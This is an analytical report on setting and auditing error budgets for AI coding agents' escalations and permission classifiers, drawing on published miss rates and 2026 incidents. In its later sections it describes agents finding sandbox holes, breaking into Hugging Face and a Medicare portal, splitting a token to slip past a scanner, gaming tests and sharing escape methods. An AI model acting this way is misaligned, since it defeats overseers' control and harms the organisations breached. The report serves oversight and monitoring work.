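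The operator must also count actions that skip the check. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier replaces most approval prompts. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and decides which actions to block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits to files inside the project bypass the classifier because users can review them later. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which produced 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8 percent were edits that the classifier never saw. The missed fraction was 70.3 percent among the actions the classifier judged and 81.0 percent among all 253. A trauma center's audit can miss undertriage in the same way if it leaves out patients whom crews took elsewhere.

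For most operators, the best unit is probably the single action that changes something, whether or not it went through the check. Reviewers who label these actions should see the steps that led to each one.

### Writing the reference standard

A workable standard is that an action needed a human if a reviewer who knew the user's request and the action's effects would have stopped or changed it. Counting only actions that caused harm would be more objective, but it would leave out serious cases that happened to end well, as using death as the standard does in trauma.

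The user's own answer to an approval prompt is the easiest label to collect and probably the worst. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had refused. These counts are enough to score auto mode under two standards.

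| Reference standard | Missed fraction | Blocks that count as false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The command was dangerous | 116 / 1,053 = 11% | 0 / 937 = 0% |
| The tester refused it | 6 / 143 = 4% | 800 / 937 = 85% |

If testers' answers were used as labels, the classifier would seem to miss few dangerous commands and raise mostly false alarms. An operator who made it more permissive in response would make it worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly concludes from users' accounts that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than a preference.

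Reviewers also need to see what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command for cleaning and rebuilding a project. It deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file in each project defines what "clean" means, so nobody could label the command correctly from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files.

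Informed reviewers will still disagree about which actions need a human. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 agent actions in the roles of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, leaving 38 for a human, while the cautious one considered 45 safe, leaving 80. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Turan simulated the reviewers and chose mostly hard cases, so real reviewers may agree more often on ordinary actions. A company can have two people label each case separately and a third settle the differences. It should publish the rate of disagreement alongside the missed fraction, since a 5 percent limit is hard to interpret if reviewers can't agree on what counts as a miss.

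### Severity tiers

An overall limit of 5 percent allows 50 misses a month, and all 50 could be among the most harmful actions. The company can prevent this by sorting serious actions into tiers and giving each tier its own limit. Anthropic has used a scale that could be a starting point. It runs from 0 for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, through 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company.

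The tiers below are invented.

| Tier | Serious actions a month | Limit on missed fraction | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: irreversible loss, or a leak outside the company | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Major: damage to a live service that staff can repair | 400 | 3% | 12 |
| Moderate: unwanted changes that staff can easily undo | 500 | 7% | 35 |

Together these limits allow 48 misses, or 4.8 percent. The company can base the limits on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, as in the cost threshold for trauma. Turan treats missing an action that should never run as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and missing one that only needed approval as 5 times as bad. He chose these values rather than estimating them. On his difficult test set, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty under these values.

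As with the Injury Severity Score, reviewers may learn the severity only afterwards. The agent has to act on what it can see beforehand, such as which tool it is about to use and whether the target is a live system. For the worst tier, a fixed rule may therefore be safer than a score. In Claude Code, the classifier should never approve actions in the "hard denies" category, which includes sending code or secrets outside. OpenAI's rule for its coding agent, Codex, is more flexible. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, an automatic reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization.

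Strict limits take many cases to verify. To show with 95 percent confidence that the missed fraction is below 1 percent, the company would need 299 severe cases with no misses, which is three months' worth.

### Capping escalations by reviewer hours

Reviewing 2,800 escalations a month at five minutes each takes about 233 hours. If one person can review carefully for four hours a day, or about 80 hours a month, the company needs three reviewers. Two reviewers would have 160 hours, enough for 1,920 escalations. Since 950 of those are serious, at most 970 can be false alarms.

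The 35 percent limit from trauma care would be much stricter. Matrix overtriage of 35 percent allows 950 × 0.35 / 0.65, or about 511 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. The agents' escalations would need a likelihood ratio of about 184, compared with 51 now. The company's work doesn't require a 35 percent limit, and if it has three reviewers, they can handle overtriage of 66 percent. A cap in hours is also easier to enforce, because the company can count escalations without deciding which were justified.

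The case for a cap is based on approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97 percent according to the later one. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they review a whole plan more carefully than a single command. But these rates don't prove carelessness, since most prompts are harmless and users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

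Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* gives a more favorable account, in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers the same research, describes the rise in interruptions as small.

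The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence. Even early in a session, they refused only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, and fatigue lowered that to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so real users may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the 17 percent figure suggests that showing people fewer prompts will not be enough if the prompts don't help them recognize danger.

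The company therefore has to consider what happens after an escalation. If its reviewers stop 90 percent of the 950 serious actions they see, 145 of the 1,000 still go ahead. If they perform like the testers, 871 go ahead, and making the agents escalate more will hardly help.

Turan simulates the effect of escalations tiring a reviewer. In his model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, and each further review lowers the chance of a catch by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 50 reviews and 125 actions to judge, escalating everything let 39 percent of the dangerous actions through, while escalating only the riskiest 72 percent let 22 percent through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. The simulated results depend on the assumed decline, which Turan did not measure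 in people, so a company can't use them to find its own best escalation rate.

Overloaded users also bypass the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, where some users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. Too many false alarms can therefore cause misses that never appear in the escalation log.

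Agents can also produce work faster than people can review it. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51 percent while review capacity stayed flat. Meta responded with an automated reviewer. The changes it approved had one-fiftieth the production incident rate of human-reviewed code, though it presumably handled the safer changes. Another option is to confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm and needs no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84 percent reduction in Claude Code's approval prompts from this approach.

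### Setting the threshold on labelled cases

Suppose a monitor gives each action a risk score and escalates those at or above a threshold. Models vary too much in when they escalate to use the simpler method of telling the agent how bad each error is and letting it decide when to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on recorded human decisions such as loan approvals. Each model made a prediction, usually after learning how accurate such predictions were, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. If errors are weighed as in trauma triage and a wrong action is four times as bad as a review, a model should escalate whenever its probability of being right is below 75 percent. The models' own thresholds, meaning the accuracy at which they escalated half the time, ranged from about 53 percent to more than 100. A threshold above 100 percent means that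 a model would usually escalate even when it was certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. When the models weren't given the accuracy figure, they overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons.

Instructions helped only sometimes. Telling one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, about the fourfold cost raised its share of correct decisions from 62.0 to 63.9 percent, or to 78.8 percent when it also reasoned at length first. After further training, it was almost perfect when the prompt stated the accuracy, but right only about 84 percent of the time without that figure, which a deployed agent will seldom have. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies agents that hand over to a stronger model rather than a person, likewise finds that success depends on how well the agent's confidence matches reality.

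An operator can avoid relying on the model's confidence by setting the threshold on labelled cases. The score then only has to rank serious actions above harmless ones. A method called conformal risk control says how many misses to allow. In the version by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, λ is a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, R(λ) is the average loss over n labelled cases, B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit. The operator picks the smallest λ for which:

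[n / (n + 1)] × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here a missed serious action has a loss of 1 and a caught one a loss of 0, so B is 1. If the threshold misses k of the n labelled serious cases, R(λ) is k / n, and the rule becomes:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 labelled serious cases and a 5 percent limit, k + 1 can be at most 0.05 × 201 = 10.05, so the threshold may miss at most nine of them. The 1 added to k counts the next case as a certain miss. The operator sorts the 200 risk scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the tenth, which leaves nine cases below it if no scores are tied. The method needs at least 19 serious cases for a 5 percent limit and 99 for a 1 percent limit, and at those minimums it allows no misses.

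The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of cases the operator might have labelled. With any particular set of 200, there is a 45 percent chance that the true missed fraction is above 5 percent, and about a 5 percent chance that it is above 7.7 percent. An operator who wants 95 percent confidence that the fraction is within the 5 percent limit should allow only 4 misses, by the same reasoning that required 59 serious cases without a miss in a trauma audit.

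The method also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, which means that the next serious action is as likely as any of the 200 labelled ones to have any given rank when all are ordered by score. A new model, a new tool, an attacker or the way the operator found the cases can break this assumption. At 1 percent prevalence, a random sample needs about 20,000 actions to yield 200 serious ones. Labelling only actions that somebody already flagged takes much less work, but it leaves out the kinds of action nobody notices. Actions from the same session are also likely to be similar, so 200 cases from 20 sessions provide less information than 200 from separate sessions.

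Conformal risk control suits the missed fraction because making the system more cautious can only reduce it. Matrix overtriage can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered, because the system then escalates more serious actions and more harmless ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail badly for such measures. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) recovers an approximate guarantee when there are many labelled cases for each candidate threshold. The company doesn't need such a guarantee for its cap on hours, because it can apply any threshold to last month's actions and count the escalations.

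If the threshold that allows 9 misses produces more than 1,920 escalations a month, two reviewers can't meet both limits. The company then has to pay for more review, give the agents less to do or find a score that separates the two groups better.

### When a limit is broken

The company should respond differently depending on which limit is exceeded. If the agents miss too many serious actions, it can lower the threshold or withdraw the tools involved until it has found the cause. If they use too many reviewer hours, it can safely raise the threshold only if the missed fraction is well within its limit, because raising the threshold increases that fraction. Otherwise it should add reviewers or assign fewer tasks to agents. The company also has to decide what happens to an escalation that nobody answers. If the action goes ahead after a delay, correct escalations will become misses when reviewers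 are overloaded.

Claude Code's classifier gives a reason with each block so that the agent can try a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. Anthropic says it ends the session if there is no user to ask. Because the rule depends only on blocks within a single session, it would not detect that the classifier had begun to miss dangerous commands more often. Manual approval is also a weak fallback if users catch as few dangerous commands as the testers did.

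The company should write down these consequences, and how much evidence counts as a breach, before it has any results. Otherwise, staff who dislike the results can reclassify some missed actions as not serious, which would lower the missed fraction without making the agents safer.

### Published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results for the classifiers that approve actions in their coding agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which reviews actions that would leave Codex's sandbox.

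| System and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, actions by Anthropic's employees' agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| The same, fast first stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% of 1,053 | |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |
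| Codex Auto-review, synthetic cases of exceeding the request | 9.7% | |
| Codex Auto-review, requests to leave the sandbox | | 0.9% |

The most realistic estimate of auto mode's miss rate, 17 percent, is also the least precise, because it rests on nine misses in 52 cases (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 30 percent). Anthropic drew those cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. OpenAI compared its reviewer's decisions with users' approvals, so some of the refusals in its 0.9 percent figure may have been correct.

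The 70.3 percent and 17 percent figures are compatible. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their workload of requests, which they wrote to leave the target or the risk unclear. But a company whose employees give vague instructions may get results closer to theirs.

Auto mode's two stages show the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. The first stage flags anything suspicious, and the second reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them. With the invented company's actions, the first stage alone would catch 934 serious cases and raise 8,415 false alarms. Both stages together would catch 830 and raise 396, for a matrix overtriage of 32 percent. The second stage is worth using only if a miss is less bad than about 77 false alarms. If just one action in 1,000 is serious, that threshold rises to about 780.

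A block in these systems usually takes far less than five minutes of a reviewer's time, because the agent tries something else. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative count of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which refused 7, and only 3 reached the user. These products therefore send very few cases to a person, and their block rates do not measure how often they escalate.

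Better information can reduce both errors at once. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows a classifier what changed before deciding whether to keep the result. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command. Without the record of changes, their classifier allowed harm in 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8 percent of the safe ones. With the record, those rates fell to 7.8 and 1.0 percent. Auto mode, which they ran with another company's model as the classifier, allowed harm in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 3.9 percent of the safe ones. The tasks favor Caper because the researchers hid the harm where only a trial run would reveal it. A trial run also can't undo a message that has already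 left the sandbox.

No developer appears to have published a two-sided budget. Anthropic and OpenAI report errors in both directions, but neither states a limit set beforehand or what it would do if its classifier exceeded one. Anthropic says that whether its 17 percent miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It calls the rate a substantial improvement on no checks but arguably a step back from careful manual review. An operator that adopts one of these products has to set its own limits and measure the error rates on its own agents' actions.

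## Auditing an AI agent's error budget

The invented company's agents take 100,000 actions a month. Of these, 1,000 need a human, and the agents fail to escalate 50 of those, which is exactly the company's 5 percent limit on the missed fraction. The company can't know this, because the 50 missed actions are scattered among the 97,200 that the agents didn't escalate. An audit has to find enough of them to estimate the total.

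The audit, like the budget, has to use the missed fraction, because agents that never escalated anything would have a matrix undertriage of only 1 percent. Reviewers have already seen the 950 serious actions that the agents escalated, so the only unknown is the number of misses, M:

Missed fraction = M / (950 + M)

### Reviewing actions that nobody escalated

The simplest approach is to review a random sample of the 97,200 actions, but only one in 1,944 is a miss. Checking 1,000 actions at five minutes each takes 83 hours, about a month of careful work for one more reviewer, and there is a 60 percent chance that the sample contains no misses.

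Reviewers can use a risk score to pick the actions most likely to be misses. Suppose the riskiest 4,860 of the unescalated actions contain 40 of the 50 misses. That group has about one miss per 122 actions, so 1,000 reviews within it should turn up about eight.

The other 92,340 actions are harder to audit. If reviewers check 1,000 of them and find no misses, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the miss rate in that group is below about 3 in 1,000, so the group could still contain about 277 misses. With the 40 in the riskier group, the total could be about 317, a missed fraction of 25 percent.

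Human review of samples can't certify a 5 percent limit on its own. With 40 misses already known, the company can meet its limit only if the low-risk group contains 10 or fewer. To rule out an eleventh, reviewers would have to read about 22,000 of those actions without finding a miss. That would take 23 people, while the company needs only three to handle all its escalations. If the company instead pooled a year of samples and reviewers found no misses in 12,000 actions, there could still be 23 misses a month in the low-risk group, which would put the overall miss rate at 6.2 percent. Pooling also requires that the agents stay the same all year.

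The estimate is also unstable. When reviewers read 1,000 of 92,340 actions, each miss they find represents about 92 misses in the full set. Finding a single miss would raise the estimated missed fraction from 4 to 12 percent.

The low-risk sample is still worth taking because it can reveal kinds of failure that the score misses. The score should not come from the monitor that decides what to escalate, because an action that the monitor underrates would then also land in the low-risk group.

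OpenAI samples in this way, with models doing most of the reviewing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring for its agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, the first layer consists of activation probes, simple classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. It also has another model, in the second layer, review a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.

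For the invented company, a 5 percent sample of the unescalated actions would be 4,860 a month and would contain two or three of the 50 misses. Even if the review found no misses in the sample, there could still be as many as 58 in total, or 5.8 percent. Finding none in a somewhat larger sample could support the 5 percent limit, but only if the reviewing model overlooked nothing.

### Planting cases with known answers

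A planted case is a serious situation that an auditor creates to test an agent. The auditor might ask the agent to tidy a dummy database in which the obvious command deletes customer records, then watch whether it escalates. Every planted case is serious, so the auditor doesn't have to search for serious cases. If the agents escalate all of 59 planted cases, the company can claim that they miss fewer than 5 percent of cases of that kind. The severe tier needs 299 cases without a miss, and planting them avoids a three-month wait for real ones.

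A test with planted cases measures the missed fraction only for cases like the planted ones. Suppose the planted cases resemble 80 percent of the company's real serious actions, and the agents miss 2 percent of those but 42 percent of the rest. The test will show 2 percent, while the true missed fraction is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 42, or 10 percent.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. In one task, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead of looking for a way around the sandbox, so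 planted cases based on their failures would not have tested for this behavior.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer in real use, which is a good reason to base planted cases on real incidents. The company then replayed a small set of the situations with new safeguards. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that those they missed had low severity, but it gives no counts. The model also may not behave the same way in a replay.

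Another OpenAI replay produced a more specific result. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, its newer monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI had also used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve monitoring for this type of behavior, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar attack.

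Models may also recognize that they are in a test and behave better or worse than usual, so planted cases could make the missed fraction look too low or too high. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how someone is testing or grading them, a habit OpenAI calls metagaming, respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use.

The Hugging Face incident shows how such reasoning can make behavior worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the correct answer. They had read about the evaluation online and believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

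In OpenAI's study, models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Planted cases are therefore more useful for comparing two models than for estimating the true missed fraction. They also become outdated, because newer models may easily detect a test environment that seemed realistic to earlier ones. Before each round, the auditor can mix planted cases with real ones and ask a person or a model to pick them out. If the planted cases can be identified, they need rewriting.

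Recognition of the test is less of a problem when a separate monitor decides what to escalate. The auditor can add a recorded serious action to the monitor's input without the working agent seeing it, though the monitor may still notice that the input is artificial.

### Reports, complaints and rollbacks

Some actions that the agent should have escalated come to light when they cause trouble. The company should log incident reports, user complaints and rollbacks, such as a restored backup or a reversed code change, and check whether an unescalated action caused each one. Rollbacks are especially useful because software records them even when nobody complains. But they will reveal few of the worst cases, such as leaks, because nobody can undo those.

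Users may not complain about a failure, or even notice it. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes using reasoning models to look for signs in users' reactions that a model has failed them, including in ways the users hadn't recognized. Reviewers could use these signs to find more cases to check.

When two searches work independently, their overlap gives an estimate of the total. This is the capture-recapture method, which biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose reviews find 20 misses in a month and reports find 10, with 4 cases on both lists. The reviews found 4 of the 10 reported cases, or 40 percent, so their 20 finds are probably about 40 percent of all misses:

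20 × 10 / 4 = 50

The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a monitor that OpenAI had run for five months on tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. The formula would therefore estimate that the monitor found everything, but employees probably report what is easiest to see, so the overlap doesn't show how many subtle cases both missed.

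Outsiders sometimes have records that the operator lacks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers used the edit history of a disused German software wiki to reconstruct the activity of OpenAI agents there, and found about 17,000 posts. Fortune (2026) reports that others traced more activity to text-sharing sites and to a public web log at Vanderbilt University. A company whose agents can reach the internet should give outsiders an address for reporting agent activity and have someone read the reports every day.

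### How late missed actions come to light

The table gives the delay between the action and the date when OpenAI found it, for six incidents in 2026.

| Incident | Date of action | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | Up to 54 days |
| Agents start writing to the German wiki | May 24 | Probably no more than 28 days |
| Model writes jailbreak-like instructions into its own work summaries | July 18 | 22 days |
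| Model uses access keys left exposed on GitHub | May 15 | 10 days |
| Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | 8 days |
| Model in training reaches the internet through a network flaw | September | 15 minutes |

The Medicare case took longest, and OpenAI found it only because of a different incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. While researching medical spending, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into another's portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by August 12, during a review of old activity, and emailed the agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

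The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and the government is investigating why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The 28-day figure for the wiki is an inference from SiliconANGLE's account. A moderator noticed the traffic in June, and visits from OpenAI's own network began on June 21. The public learned of the episode in September. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The dates for the work summaries and the exposed keys come from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, which covers six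 reports that OpenAI published together.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Because the alert had reached people, the failure on that date was the reviewers', and more escalation would not have fixed it. An audit should count such cases separately from actions that nobody escalated.

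The incident also began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behavior, according to Diario TI. Actions outside the monitored systems appear in neither the numerator nor the denominator of a missed fraction. The audit therefore needs a list of everything the agents run on, checked against records the monitor doesn't produce, such as network logs and cloud bills.

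These delays may be shorter than typical, because the table can include only failures that someone has found. OpenAI's review of past activity covered 50 petabytes of data, and AI picked out material for people to read, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the company had alerted more than 100 organizations by early October.

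An audit of June that closed at the end of July would have left out the Medicare breach. The hypothetical company should keep each month's count open for at least 90 days and republish the missed fraction as late cases arrive. The September incident suggests that close monitoring can greatly shorten the delay, since a person began reviewing that alert three minutes after it appeared, while the training run was still going.

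### Labelling the sample

Reviewers should not know whether the agent escalated an action. Otherwise they may assume that escalated actions were serious and unescalated ones were harmless, which would make the agent look more accurate than it is. The company can mix escalated and unescalated actions in one queue and remove the risk scores. Reviewers still need the user's request, the steps before the action and its effects. For each serious case, they should also record whether the agent could have known it was serious, as in trauma case review.

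When misses are rare, even small labelling errors can greatly distort the estimate of how many there are. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 1 percent of harmless actions as serious. In a random sample of 1,000 unescalated actions, they will report about 10 false misses and, on average, half a real one. Scaled up to 97,200 actions, that gives an estimate of 1,021 misses and a missed fraction of 52 percent. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss. Someone should also reread some of the actions that the first reviewer cleared, to find misses that the reviewer overlooked.

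Simple agreement between reviewers is a poor check, because they will agree on nearly everything that is harmless. Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 actions and each marks ten as serious, but they have only five in common. They agree on 990 actions, or 99 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, here 98.02 percent:

κ = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.49

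That is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The company should publish this figure instead of the 99 percent, and rewrite its reference standard if reviewers keep disagreeing about the same kind of action.

### Rates, charts and model changes

The company needs separate rates for each severity tier and type of task, because a good average can hide poor results on one type of task, just as it can hide poor triage of older patients in trauma care.

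Control charts work better here than in most hospitals because the company can plant as many test cases as it needs. With 200 planted cases a month and a usual miss rate of 5 percent, the upper control limit is 9.6 percent, so 20 or more misses would trigger an investigation. If the true miss rate doubled, there would be a slightly better than even chance of exceeding the limit in the first month.

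That calculation and the 59-case rule both assume that errors are independent. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, and a request that fools one will probably fool many. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, where g is the number of cases in each related group and r is the correlation between them:

Design effect = 1 + (g − 1) × r

If the company's 1,000 serious actions come in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the design effect is 4.8, so they provide about as much information as 208 independent cases. Claiming a miss rate below 5 percent would then require 283 cases without a miss instead of 59.

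Agents can also pass failures to one another. On the German wiki they traded methods of escaping the sandbox, and before the Hugging Face breach they shared stolen credentials through the message board. Mediafax reports that OpenAI is concerned that such channels undermine the assumption that its training and evaluation runs are independent. An audit should therefore report the number of separate causes as well as the number of missed actions. Fifty misses from one cause may need only one repair, but the same cause could produce 500 misses the next month.

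Each new model needs fresh measurements, because the threshold depends on future actions resembling the labelled ones. Error rates can change a lot between models, so a chart that continues unbroken across a model change would not describe either model accurately. Mediafax reports that during the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or misbehave in similar ways in 2.15 percent of the summaries the model wrote for its own later use. For the later GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 0.27 percent.

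The schedule below would suit the invented company.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Every day | Answers alerts about severe actions and reads reports from outside |
| Every week | Reviews samples from the high-risk and low-risk groups and runs planted cases |
| Every month | Calculates missed fractions by tier and task type, reviewer hours and kappa, and updates the control charts |
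| Every quarter | Revises earlier months with late cases, replaces stale planted cases and looks for systems that nobody monitors |
| Before a new model or tool goes live | Runs the planted cases, resets the threshold on newly labelled actions and starts new charts |

After a model change, the company should also give the agent only a small share of the work at first and review more of that work than usual. The new failures of OpenAI's long-horizon model appeared during limited use of this kind.

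### Gaming the measures

Staff or agents can improve the numbers without making anything safer, for example by splitting one action into several. If the company counts each of its 950 correct escalations as two steps but each miss as one, the missed fraction falls from 5 to 2.6 percent (50 of 1,950). A written rule for what counts as one action prevents this.

An agent can also split an action to get past a check. When a scanner stopped OpenAI's long-horizon model from using a login token, the model broke the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. It said openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Someone reading the whole session would have seen the purpose, but a check on single commands might have missed it. OpenAI has since added a monitor that follows the entire sequence of actions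 and can pause the session.

Agents can also lower the missed fraction by flooding reviewers with escalations. Suppose they start escalating 10,000 actions a month, including 990 of the 1,000 serious ones. The missed fraction falls to 1 percent, but if the extra work reduces the share of escalated serious actions that reviewers stop from 90 to 60 percent, 406 serious actions go ahead instead of 145. The cap on reviewer hours discourages this. The company should also report how many serious actions went ahead for any reason. To measure how many of those the reviewers let through, it can plant dangerous actions in their queue.

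Planted cases have to stay out of the monthly totals, because a thousand easy ones, all caught, would halve the reported missed fraction. If a developer rewards an agent in training for avoiding the monitor's alerts, the agent may learn to hide its behavior instead of changing it. OpenAI's October account discusses this risk separately.

### Duties to audit and report

Current rules deal mainly with incidents that a company has already found. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers detecting, triaging and investigating critical safety incidents, and reporting them to outside bodies. The EU code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises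 a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that agents filling a disused wiki with messages don't clearly fit either category.

OpenAI has tried to fill that gap with a voluntary scheme. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behavior. Mediafax reports that the scheme is meant to release information even before OpenAI has established a cause or a remedy. The company has not set itself a deadline for telling those affected. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in October that it contacts them once it is confident in its findings, and that governments should decide on deadlines. He also said that OpenAI should have been much faster in the Australian case.

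A duty to report incidents doesn't require a company to look for them, and a company that searches less will have less to report. The American College of Surgeons goes further by requiring trauma centers to monitor their undertriage and overtriage rates, though it no longer sets a limit on either. OpenAI's published commitments don't appear to require it to measure the fraction of incidents it misses. The company warns that its six September reports are individual cases and do not measure how often its models behave as described.
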